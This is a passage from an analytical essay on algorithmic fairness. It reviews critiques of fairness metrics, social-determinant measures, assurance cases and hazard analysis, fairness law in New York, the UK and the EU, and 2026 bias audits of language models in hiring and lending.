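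This argument is strong because it explains how a society can be unjust even when a model is accurate, without assuming that anyone made a technical error. But it doesn't follow that the bank's model is itself unfair. Someone could accept the whole example and conclude that the remedy is to change housing policy, not the model.

Some critics even argue that correcting the model can make matters worse. In *Rethinking Fairness*, Weinberg (2022) surveyed 58 works published between 2015 and 2021 and sorted their criticisms into nine themes, including how developers formulate problems, how companies use fairness research to avoid regulation, and how rarely the people affected take part in design. In several of the works, critics ask whether some systems should exist at all, a question people overlook when they fall into the solutionism trap.

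A system can improve on a fairness metric and still be objectionable. In one of Weinberg's examples, Uber could ensure that drivers of every group find passengers equally often and earn similar amounts, while its algorithm keeps everyone's pay low. In another, face recognition makes more mistakes with women of color, but correcting this may only make them easier to watch. Weinberg calls the problem predatory inclusion, because a marginalized group gains equal treatment from a system that harms it.

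Weinberg also worries that a better tool can weaken support for a larger reform. A more accurate pretrial risk score, for instance, may draw political effort away from ending cash bail. But it could also help the reform if it persuaded nervous legislators that most defendants can safely go home. Which happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between places.

Weinberg also criticizes some research that tries to expose injustice. One study used machine learning to examine New York's stop-and-frisk policy, which had police stop and search people on the street. It found that the stops were racially discriminatory and often lacked reasonable suspicion, and it proposed rules to help officers stop fewer people who were carrying nothing illegal. Weinberg objects that the study left out wider problems, such as the criminalization of poverty, and that its proposed reform could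 make policing look more legitimate than it is. That may be right about policing as a whole, but the reform would still benefit people whom police would otherwise have searched for no good reason. Weinberg accepts that less radical measures can be useful.

Because Weinberg included only works framed as critiques, the survey can't show how widely researchers share these views. It is more useful as a list of ways an apparently successful correction can fail to address the unfairness.

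### Measuring social conditions

If social conditions cause much unfairness, auditors need a way to measure them. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), including Kasirzadeh, propose one in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. Their proposal turns part of the philosophical argument into something a statistician could use.

They define a social determinant by three conditions. It must describe a shared context, such as a neighborhood or an institution, not an individual. Differences between contexts must result largely from social forces, such as public investment. And if it is an average over people, the boundaries used must not have been drawn according to those people's characteristics.

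| Variable | Social determinant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant's race | No | It describes an individual |
| A zip code | No | It is only a label, though it may point to real conditions |
| School funding per pupil in a zip code | Yes | Residents share it, and policy shapes it |
| Racial composition of a zip code | Yes | The boundaries follow postal routes, not race |
| Racial composition of a redlined district | No | Officials drew the boundaries partly by race |

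Distinguishing a zip code from its school funding is useful because a government can increase the funding but can't improve a zip code. Fairness researchers often discard such information. The Adult data set, which they commonly use to test new methods, contains no addresses.

#### How a correction by group can add injustice

Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to show what can go wrong when a correction is based only on group membership. Applicants come from a rich region or a poor one, and minority applicants are more likely than others to come from the poor one. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared on average, but within each region preparation does not depend on race. A selective college reserves some places for minority applicants.

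An invented example shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and the college reserves 40 of these for minority applicants.

| | Poor region | Rich region |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 150 | 50 |
| Majority applicants | 250 | 550 |
| Share of applicants who score at least 80 | 16% | 32% |
| Share of applicants who score at least 90 | 2% | 10% |

The college can fill the 40 reserved places with minority applicants who score at least 80. Of these, 24 come from the poor region and 16 from the rich one. It fills the other 60 places with majority applicants who score at least 90. Five of them come from the poor region and 55 from the rich one. A majority applicant from the poor region now needs a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region, despite having had fewer opportunities.

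This is a real injustice, but compared with having no quota, the quota harms one disadvantaged group while helping the poor region as a whole. Suppose that 4% of applicants from the poor region and 14% from the rich region score at least 87. Without a quota, the college could fill its places by admitting all of them. Ten majority applicants from the poor region would get in instead of five, but the total from that region would be 16 instead of 29. Tang and colleagues object to correcting for race without considering where people live, but they don't conclude that the college should ignore race.

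Tang and colleagues prove that the quota imposes this higher requirement unless there is some score that applicants from the rich region are sufficiently more likely to reach than applicants from the poor region. The required ratio depends on the size of the quota. In the example, the college admits 20% of minority applicants and 7.5% of majority applicants, so applicants from the rich region must be at least 2.7 times as likely to reach that score. They draw the paradoxical conclusion that the harm becomes more likely as the regions grow more alike.

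The theorem doesn't establish the paradox in general, because meeting its condition is necessary to avoid the harm but not sufficient. In the example, applicants from the rich region are five times as likely to score at least 90, so the condition holds, yet the harm still occurs. If the college uses one cutoff for each group, as in the example, majority applicants will face the higher cutoff no matter how unequal the regions are. The paradox could arise if the college also divided each group's places between the regions, so that applicants competed mainly with their neighbors.

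The model also assumes that all the disadvantage comes from the region, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out discrimination within schools. If teachers underrate minority pupils in both regions, a correction based only on region would miss this. A college would then have reason to consider both race and region.

#### The census and breast-screening studies

Tang and colleagues also looked for differences between people who share the same race and sex. They linked US census data to an index of area deprivation for areas of California with at least 100,000 residents. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit that treated African American women as a single group would hide these differences.

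However, the figures don't show that the areas caused the difference in income. People who earn more can afford to live in better areas, and an area counts as deprived partly because its residents are poor.

The other study used about 54,000 breast-screening records from a health system with both urban and rural patients. White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in the least deprived areas. The health system used the same screening guideline everywhere, so different medical advice does not explain the gap. Tang and colleagues think the delay reflects obstacles such as poor transport and poor access to care.

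Tang and colleagues then simulated what would happen if women in the poor region started screening at the same ages as women in the rich region. For every 10,000 women screened, early detections rose from about 1,367 to 1,461, or 7%. The simulation counts a detection as early if a woman is first screened no later than the age at which cancer develops, and it assumes that she keeps having regular screenings. It also assumes that the obstacles are already gone, so it estimates the benefit of removing them without testing any way to do so. They explicitly make no causal claim about the obstacles.

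Neither study evaluates a predictive model. They are good evidence that grouping people only by race and sex hides large differences in their circumstances, but not that an audit of social determinants would change whether any particular system is judged fair. To make such audits possible, Tang and colleagues propose "Social Determinant Parity", which compares a model's outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation.

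Tang and colleagues' metric is calculated like an ordinary fairness metric, with neighborhoods in place of protected groups. They argue, reasonably, that its purpose is different, because they want to find conditions that a government could change, not merely to make a model perform equally everywhere. But because the calculation is the same, the metric will still conflict with other fairness metrics when areas have different base rates.

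### What can a developer do about society?

The obvious objection is that a developer can't correct unfairness in society. The people who built the health program's algorithm could not give patients time off work or restore their trust in doctors. Lazar and Stone worry, too, that engineers who tried to correct that unfairness through a model could bypass the democratic process.

Kasirzadeh adopts Young's forward-looking idea of responsibility, in which people who take part in the processes that produce an injustice share a responsibility to help change them, even if they are not to blame for it. A lender's data scientist did not cause the housing shortage, but the lender makes money from decisions that depend on it. This responsibility is limited by what a person can do, and people usually have to meet it together, so a developer doesn't have to repair society alone or settle political questions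 inside a model.

Developers can measure disparities. The finding that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less than care for equally sick white patients is as much about the health system as about the algorithm. A hospital that knows this can ask whether longer opening hours or free transport would help, and elected officials can debate who should pay. In this case, measurement informs the democratic process rather than bypassing it.

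A developer can also decline to build a model. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, suggest two warning signs: a characteristic such as ethnicity influences nearly every piece of information the model would use, or earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behavior to get around them. In such cases, they think, the model would only cover up a system that needs fundamental change.

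Refusal also has drawbacks. A rival may build the system with less care, and the organization may keep relying on human decisions that are no better, as Amsterdam did when it returned to its caseworkers. An individual employee may be able to refuse only by resigning. The power to refuse is more useful when held by the people a system will affect, and one of the works in Weinberg's survey proposes giving them a veto during design. Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check but had no power to stop it.

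For many systems, the best place for a correction also depends on how soon people need it. If hospitals removed the barriers to care, spending on Black patients would rise toward spending on equally sick white patients, and even an algorithm that predicted cost would become fairer. That could take many years, and patients who are ill now need an algorithm with a better target than cost. But changing the target will shrink the gap that unequal access to care creates in the algorithm's scores, so the unequal access will be easier to overlook. Hospitals should therefore keep comparing spending on equally sick Black and white patients, even after the algorithm stops predicting cost.

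## Can claims about a whole system be checked?

A hospital that chose a better prediction target and kept comparing its spending on equally sick patients could reasonably call its program fairer than before, but it would struggle to express the reasons in one number. An outsider can check a fairness metric by recomputing it. The claim that a whole system is fair at every stage is much larger, and anyone who makes it has to offer other evidence that people can check.

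### Assurance cases

Kaas and colleagues propose an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims, each backed by evidence. They borrow the idea from safety engineering, where developers use assurance cases to justify confidence in systems that could kill people.

An assurance case starts with a top-level claim, such as "this diagnostic tool is fair". That claim is too broad to prove or disprove, so whoever writes the case divides it into intermediate claims, and keeps dividing those until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Minutes of meetings might support a claim about who took part in the design. A table of error rates might support a claim about a fairness metric, so an assurance case can include metrics as well as replace them. If it takes specialist knowledge to see why some evidence supports a claim, the case should explain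 the connection in terms a lay person can follow.

Kaas and colleagues illustrate the method with a tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes are at high or low risk of developing hypertension, for example within six months. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 records from general practices in Bradford, England, and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often, such as body mass index and blood cell counts. Where a measurement was missing, they filled in the average from other patients' records. They trained four standard models and combined their predictions.

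One branch of an assurance case for this tool could run as follows:

1. The tool is fair.
2. It does not discriminate against patients.
3. It does not discriminate against marginalized groups of patients.
4. It is as reliable for those groups as for other patients, and the way the developers prepared the data did not make it less so.

Kaas and colleagues give the first three claims. The fourth is one way to continue from them, and it is specific enough to compare with what the developers did.

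| Smaller claim | What the developers did | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The selected records represent the patients the tool will serve | Kept 42,000 of 476,000 records | The age, sex and ethnicity of patients in both sets |
| The measurements suit every group | Took the 20 most common ones and consulted a clinician | How often each measurement is missing in each group |
| Filling the gaps did not distort the predictions | Used averages from other patients | Error rates for patients with many gaps, and results from another method |
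| The tool is equally reliable for each group | Reported accuracy and Cohen's kappa | False positive and false negative rates for each group |

Filling in missing values with averages could easily cause unfairness. Suppose one group has 900 patients, all with a recorded BMI, and their average is 30. A smaller group has 100 patients with an average of 35, but half of them have no BMI on record. The average of the recorded values is about 30.3, so the developers would enter 30.3 for 50 people whose real average is 35. If a higher BMI raises the predicted risk, the tool will tend to underestimate their risk. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), warns in its guidance on fairness that filling in missing values can introduce bias in this way.

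The measures of performance would probably not reveal the problem. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for the agreement that would arise by chance if the tool made the same number of high-risk predictions at random:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose 30% of patients in both groups develop hypertension, and the tool wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If it catches 90% of the cases in both groups, its accuracy is 90% and its kappa is 0.77. If it catches 90% in the larger group but only 50% in the smaller one, accuracy falls to 88.8% and kappa to 0.74. A developer who saw only the second pair of figures would have no reason to suspect that the tool was missing half the cases in the smaller group.

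To their credit, Kaas and colleagues are open about these weaknesses, even though two of them helped to develop the tool. They acknowledge that the developers chose the models because other researchers often used them, and chose accuracy and kappa because the software reported them by default. They say an assurance case should justify both choices, along with the method for filling gaps.

But they illustrate a method and do not present a finished case for the tool, report its results for separate groups, or test whether writing a case makes anyone's treatment fairer. A test would have to compare similar projects with and without an assurance case, and measure what happened to the patients.

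### Could a developer argue for anything?

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may collect the evidence that supports it and leave out the rest. This has happened in safety engineering. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people who worked on it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

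A claim can also be too vague for any evidence to count against it. Kaas and colleagues want a case to show that an "appropriately diverse" team designed the system, and suggest documents and meeting records as evidence. These can show who attended, but not whether the team was diverse enough or whether anyone listened to them. A more useful claim would be one that a reader could check, such as that patients from each of the area's main ethnic groups attended the meetings where the team chose the measurements, and that the team recorded each objection and how it responded.

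Even a specific and honest case may be weaker than it looks. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The case may also omit an eleventh claim that matters, and evidence for the ten it includes cannot show that the list is complete.

The main reply is that people can contest a written argument, so even a wrong one is useful if readers can find the step where it goes wrong. A reader told only that the hypertension tool is 89% accurate has little to object to, but after reading the branch above, they can ask what happened to the other 434,000 records, or ask the developers to fill the gaps differently and run the model again.

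This reply is good but depends on conditions that the method cannot guarantee. The developer has to publish the case, or at least show it to someone independent. The reader needs time and some expertise. Most importantly, someone must be required to answer the objection. Otherwise, the organization can go ahead despite it, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check.

An assurance case can address part of this problem by including a claim about who has the power to change the system. Kaas and colleagues want evidence that a qualified person or team can start the process of updating the system, and that the organization has set thresholds for updating or withdrawing it. A hospital could name the person and state that they will suspend the tool if, say, it misses 10 percentage points more cases in one group than in another. This commitment would be easy to check and harder to ignore than a general promise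 to monitor fairness.

### Starting from what could go wrong

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* starts with the ways a process could be unfair. A team that started instead with the claim that its system is fair would tend to look for evidence that supports it. Analysts draw a diagram of the process, look for hazards at each step, and trace how each hazard could affect later decisions. They rate each hazard's impact and likelihood and combine the ratings into a risk level. A high-impact hazard is high risk if it is likely to occur and medium risk if it would occur only rarely. Finally, they propose a safeguard for each hazard.

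The researchers applied the method to hiring at a manufacturer of industrial machinery with about 2,000 staff and at a school with about 150 staff within a Swiss university. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the university. Many had nothing to do with AI. For example, the manufacturer could appoint an internal candidate without comparing them with anyone outside, and senior members could dominate the university's selection committees. One of the hazards that involved AI was new. If the university used a language model to write interview questions, candidates who had practiced with the same model might have an advantage.

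Two analysts examined each process separately before comparing findings, which gives some idea of how reliable the method is. At the manufacturer, seven of the 15 hazards appeared in both analyses and eight in only one. At the university, six of the 14 appeared in both. An organization that relied on a single analyst could have missed as many as six of the manufacturer's hazards.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the total number of hazards, including those both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. At the manufacturer, one analyst found nine hazards and the other found 13, with seven in common, which suggests a total of 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17. The same calculation for the university gives 16 or 17. Both estimates are probably too low, because two people are more likely to agree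 on obvious hazards than on subtle ones.

Staff at the two organizations then reviewed the results. The manufacturer's representative accepted most of the hazards and thought nothing important was missing. The university's staff rejected one hazard because someone was already responsible for checking that each professorial appointment followed the procedure. They also pointed out that the analysis did not cover informal or exceptional arrangements in what one of them called the "messy world around these processes". If favoritism happens mostly through such arrangements, a diagram of the official process will not show it.

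People who agreed on a hazard sometimes disagreed on the remedy. The analysts worried that the layout of a résumé could influence reviewers, and proposed that all applicants fill in a standard form. The manufacturer's representative considered the hazard very realistic but rejected the form as too impersonal. The university's staff liked the idea of having committee members write down their assessments before a discussion, so that quieter members would have a say.

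This is reasonable evidence that the method helps people notice problems, but weaker evidence that the resulting list is accurate. Only three staff members took part across the two organizations, and the manufacturer's feedback session lasted 30 minutes. No job applicants took part, although they would know most about how the process treated them. The researchers did not test whether other analysts would give the same risk ratings, and neither organization put the proposed safeguards into practice as part of the study.

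Hazard analysis and assurance cases could still work well together. If people with no stake in the project listed the hazards, whoever wrote the assurance case would have to address a given set of claims and would find it harder to choose only the convenient ones.

### What developers do now

Both methods require much more than most teams seem to do now. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* reports on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Ten said their organizations did not officially document fairness requirements, and some of these relied on conversations in meetings. Eleven used no particular technique to make their systems fairer.

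Very few participants in the study used an explicit fairness metric, though the reported figures are inconsistent. In the main text and one table, three participants used one, 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. In another table, the numbers are two, eight and 16. One participant thought that a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The same confusion of accuracy with fairness could hide a failure in the hypertension tool.

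When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 participants left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. Sixteen also put new features ahead of fairness, and one of them called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another participant would deliver the system on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained, a modest step that would give them the information they need to object.

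The researchers didn't mention fairness when they recruited participants, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. But 26 volunteers, found mainly through LinkedIn, cannot show how common these habits are in the industry. Some worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, which may involve few decisions about people and give less reason to measure fairness. The interviewers also explained fairness to participants unfamiliar with it, which may have affected their later answers.

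Still, most of these developers were not using fairness metrics, which counts against the view that developers have relied on them too much. That criticism is fair when applied to the research literature. The findings also suggest that few teams will write an assurance case voluntarily. One participant said that fairness lost priority unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement, which a law can do.

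### What the law requires

Existing rules differ in scope and timing. The table compares New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the ICO's guidance for British organizations, and the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring and credit scoring.

| | New York City | ICO guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity | The model, data, human reviewers and people affected | The model, data and human oversight, and in some cases the effects on people's rights |
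| Timing | An audit at least once a year | Eight stages, from design to retirement | The whole lifecycle |
| Who does the checking | An independent auditor | The organization itself | Mostly the company that develops the system |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Guidance on existing law | Most high-risk duties postponed |

#### New York City's audits

Under New York City's law, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to assess applicants must commission an independent audit, publish a summary of it and notify the applicants. The auditor compares how often members of different groups are selected or given high scores. The law does not set a minimum ratio between the groups' rates, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

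In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders argue that purely statistical audits can approve unfair systems. They imagine an employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so the ratio between them is a perfect 1, but the auditor doesn't learn why only two women applied.

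They also describe an invented company with such a bad reputation that only very strong female candidates apply. The company hires men and women at the same rate, so judging by its records, a woman must be better qualified than a man to get a job. A model trained on those records would learn the higher standard for women, but its selection rates would still look equal.

Their remedy is to compare the applicants in the training data with the wider population, and both with the people the system assesses in use. The first comparison would alert the auditor to a shortage of women. This sensible addition shows that auditors can widen an assessment and still use numbers. But the comparison cannot explain the shortage, which could be due to the company's reputation or to the number of women trained for the job. Two of the three authors work at Eticas.ai, a company that is developing auditing software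 based on this approach, so they have a commercial interest in finding simpler audits inadequate.

A more immediate problem is that few employers seem to follow the law. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice for applicants. They could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. An employer may conclude that its tool does not influence decisions enough to count, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is true.

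Enforcement has done little to settle the question. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones at the same companies. A rule based on a simple metric should be among the easiest to check, but that helps little if employers do not publish the number and officials do not ask for it.

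#### The ICO's lifecycle guidance

The ICO asks British organizations to examine much more. It advises them to consider fairness when they formulate the problem, to check performance for separate groups and for combinations of groups, and to monitor the system in use. Organizations should record how often human reviewers override the system, and plan at the design stage how to retire a system that others depend on. They must also give people a simple way to contest decisions.

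The ICO says that metrics alone cannot show that a system is fair. It gives the example of a company that uses live facial recognition on thousands of people a day in a public place, without proper safeguards or a risk assessment. This would not become fair or lawful just because the technology was equally accurate for every group. The ICO also holds that an organization breaches the fairness principle if it processes most people's data fairly but one person's unfairly. Comparing group averages could not rule out such a breach.

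The breadth of the guidance makes it harder to enforce. An inspector can tell whether an organization keeps a record of overrides, but people may disagree about whether it framed the problem well. The guidance covers only fairness under data protection law, and refers readers elsewhere for their duties under the Equality Act.

It also contains an error that could harm patients. The ICO suggests that a diagnostic system might prioritize precision in order to avoid false negatives. But precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are correct. A team that wants to miss fewer cases should look at the true positive rate, and raising the threshold to improve precision will usually make the system miss more. Because the advice is in writing, anyone who knows the definitions can spot the error.

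#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to making a through-life approach compulsory. Companies that develop high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the lifecycle, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation, and monitor the systems after selling them. Some organizations that use these systems, including public bodies and banks that score people's credit, must first assess the effects on fundamental rights. They have to identify who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, and what the organization will do if it occurs.

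Together these documents would contain much of what an assurance case needs. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric, so a company can choose one because it suits the decision or because its system passes it. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, developers assess their own compliance. Regulators can ask for the documents later, but a rejected applicant generally cannot see them.

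Nobody knows yet how well this will work, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

#### Disparate impact in the United States

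The US federal government has moved away from policing gaps between groups. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, arguing that the rules push employers to consider race to avoid being sued. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on discrimination by organizations that receive federal funds.

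The doctrine still applies to employment despite the order, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute. Workers can still sue an employer whose hiring tool disadvantages a protected group without good reason, and some states and cities have their own rules. But with less help from federal agencies, workers have to find the evidence themselves. A published audit of the kind New York City requires would give them some evidence to start with.

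## What changes when a model has no fixed use?

New York City's auditors can compare selection rates because a hiring tool selects people. A large language model has no selection rate until someone uses it to select people. Its developer trains it on huge amounts of text so that it can follow written instructions, called prompts, on almost any subject. An employer might use it to screen résumés, a bank might use the same model to assess loans, and a parent might use it to write a bedtime story. Some organizations also use these models to build agents that take actions, such as rejecting an applicant, instead of only answering questions.

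A model with no fixed use creates problems for every position on fairness. An analyst who relies on metrics has no single outcome to compare across groups. A sociotechnical analyst has no single institution to study, and can hardly avoid the portability trap when people buy the product because it can be used in many settings. The through-life approach assumes that a team decides what a model should do and then builds it. But a bank that adopts a language model chooses its use after the developer has finished training. The bank usually can't see the training data, and the developer knows little about the bank's applicants.

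### Why the usual definitions don't fit

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main technical definitions of fairness and argues that a general-purpose model can't satisfy any of them across all its uses.

The simplest definition of fairness requires developers to leave out characteristics such as gender. Language models learn from ordinary text, which is full of this information, and they can often guess a writer's age, location and gender from online posts. Deleting it would also damage the text. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the word "Portugal", a reader could no longer guess that she went to Brazil and spoke the language.

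Group metrics, such as error-rate parity and calibration, can only be measured for a defined population. A county can check COMPAS on its own defendants, but a model with no fixed use is trained on internet text that doesn't describe an identifiable set of people, and it will serve many populations. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair on every possible distribution of data.

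Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar people are, and two people who are alike as borrowers may be very different as patients. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same output if they had belonged to another group. To check this, a developer would have to work out, for each use, what else about the person would have been different.

Another approach, fair representations, removes information about group membership from the model's internal description of a person. A bank might want gender removed, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant. If developers removed everything that might be sensitive in some setting, the model would be of little use to anyone.

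Researchers who study search engines also ask whether websites and businesses get a fair share of attention. That question still makes sense when someone asks a model for coffee shops in San Francisco. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the model may answer with information from websites the user never visits, so there is no attention to share. Two fair models can also make an unfair system when combined, as happens with hiring in stages.

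The title of the paper by Anthis and colleagues overstates its result. They acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically or measure how far a model could satisfy the metrics. The proof they cite concerns every possible distribution, whereas a bank needs fairness only for its own applicants. They also write that group metrics can't be reconciled even approximately, which seems inconsistent with the near-solutions that Bell and colleagues found in real data. But they do show that calling a general-purpose model fair means little without saying for which use and which people.

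They recommend that developers share information about how people use their models, and that researchers test models in particular contexts. Because there are too many contexts to check by hand, they also want to use AI to run some of the tests, though they warn that it could repeat the blind spots of the people who built it.

### Do standard bias tests predict bias in use?

Developers commonly test for bias with short, artificial questions. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such benchmark predicts what models do in longer, more realistic tasks. The benchmark gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compares the probabilities that the next word will be male ("he") or female ("she"). The researchers used 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. They then had models write bedtime stories about children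 who grow up to do these jobs, profiles of imaginary customers, and short passages for people learning English.

They scored every task in three ways. The male share of a model's outputs about an occupation is *m*, and the female share is *f*.

- Neutrality is the average of |*m* − *f*|, the distance from an even split.
- Skew is the average of *m* − *f*, the overall tilt toward men.
- Stereotype is the average share of outputs that match the occupation's majority gender, minus the share that don't.

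If a model makes 90% of its nurses women and 90% of its engineers men, the two imbalances cancel out and its skew is zero, but it scores 0.8 on the other two measures.

The table shows how closely the benchmark's ranking of seven models from Google's Flan-PaLM and Meta's Llama 2 families matched their ranking on each realistic task. A value of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means there was no relationship.

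| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The realistic tasks barely predicted one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 when the researchers added GPT-4 and Mixtral. A developer who showed that a model wrote unbiased bedtime stories would have learned almost nothing about whether its English lessons were biased.

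However, the study compared only seven models. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderately useful benchmark could easily have produced this table. Lum and colleagues also report that the model with the best benchmark score was never the best in any of the nine realistic comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the same would be true of a randomly chosen model about a quarter of the time. The study shows that nobody should rely on this benchmark without further evidence, but not that the benchmark is worthless. The study also covers only gender and occupation, and its models are now several generations old.

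### When equal treatment is the mistake

Many bias tests change the group mentioned in a question and count any change in the answer as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. A model could do well on those by ignoring group differences, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

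Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four benchmarks are descriptive and test facts, such as US law or which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative and contain questions that depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

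They use two scores. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the 1,000 where they don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6. Its contextual awareness, which falls when a model draws distinctions it shouldn't, is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

The researchers tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might deny it after such an instruction.

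The descriptive results are the most convincing, because a model that gets the law wrong has made a mistake under any view of fairness. The normative ones assume contested values. The "correct" answer to one question is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, which an opponent of affirmative action would reject. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise people to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

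*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognize the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Its evidence is that ten models did better when prompted to identify those differences before deciding. If this explanation is right, prompt writers can fix part of the problem.

### What audits found in 2026

In most hiring and lending decisions, equal treatment is the right standard, since an applicant's name should make no difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) audited models by giving them pairs or sets of nearly identical files to see what would change the decision.

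| Audit | Decisions | What differed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Hiring | Name | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3.5 397B, GLM-5.1 |
| Morla and colleagues | Hiring, lending, medical triage | Name | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, Llama 3.1 8B |
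| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgages | Neighborhood | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B |

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, each model judged about 24,000 pairs of candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A field experiment with large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. One model can't show what all models were like in 2023, but the gap changed across OpenAI's own models, so the timing of an audit matters. GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap. If an employer had audited GPT-3.5-turbo and then upgraded to GPT-4o-mini, its audit would have shown a gap in the opposite direction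 from the new model's.

Morla and colleagues found smaller effects, and only after correcting an error in an early draft. They made six versions of each file, with names that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the draft, they found that this gap was about 2.4 times the gap between two runs of the same file, and took that as evidence of bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is typically about 2.25 times the gap between two random scores, so chance explained nearly all of the ratio.

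In the corrected analysis, group differences were statistically significant in four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four were in hiring. In each, white men's names scored lowest, and the top and bottom groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The audit could have missed moderate effects in lending and triage. It also provides little evidence about agents that work through many steps, because the models made each decision in a single reply and used no tools.

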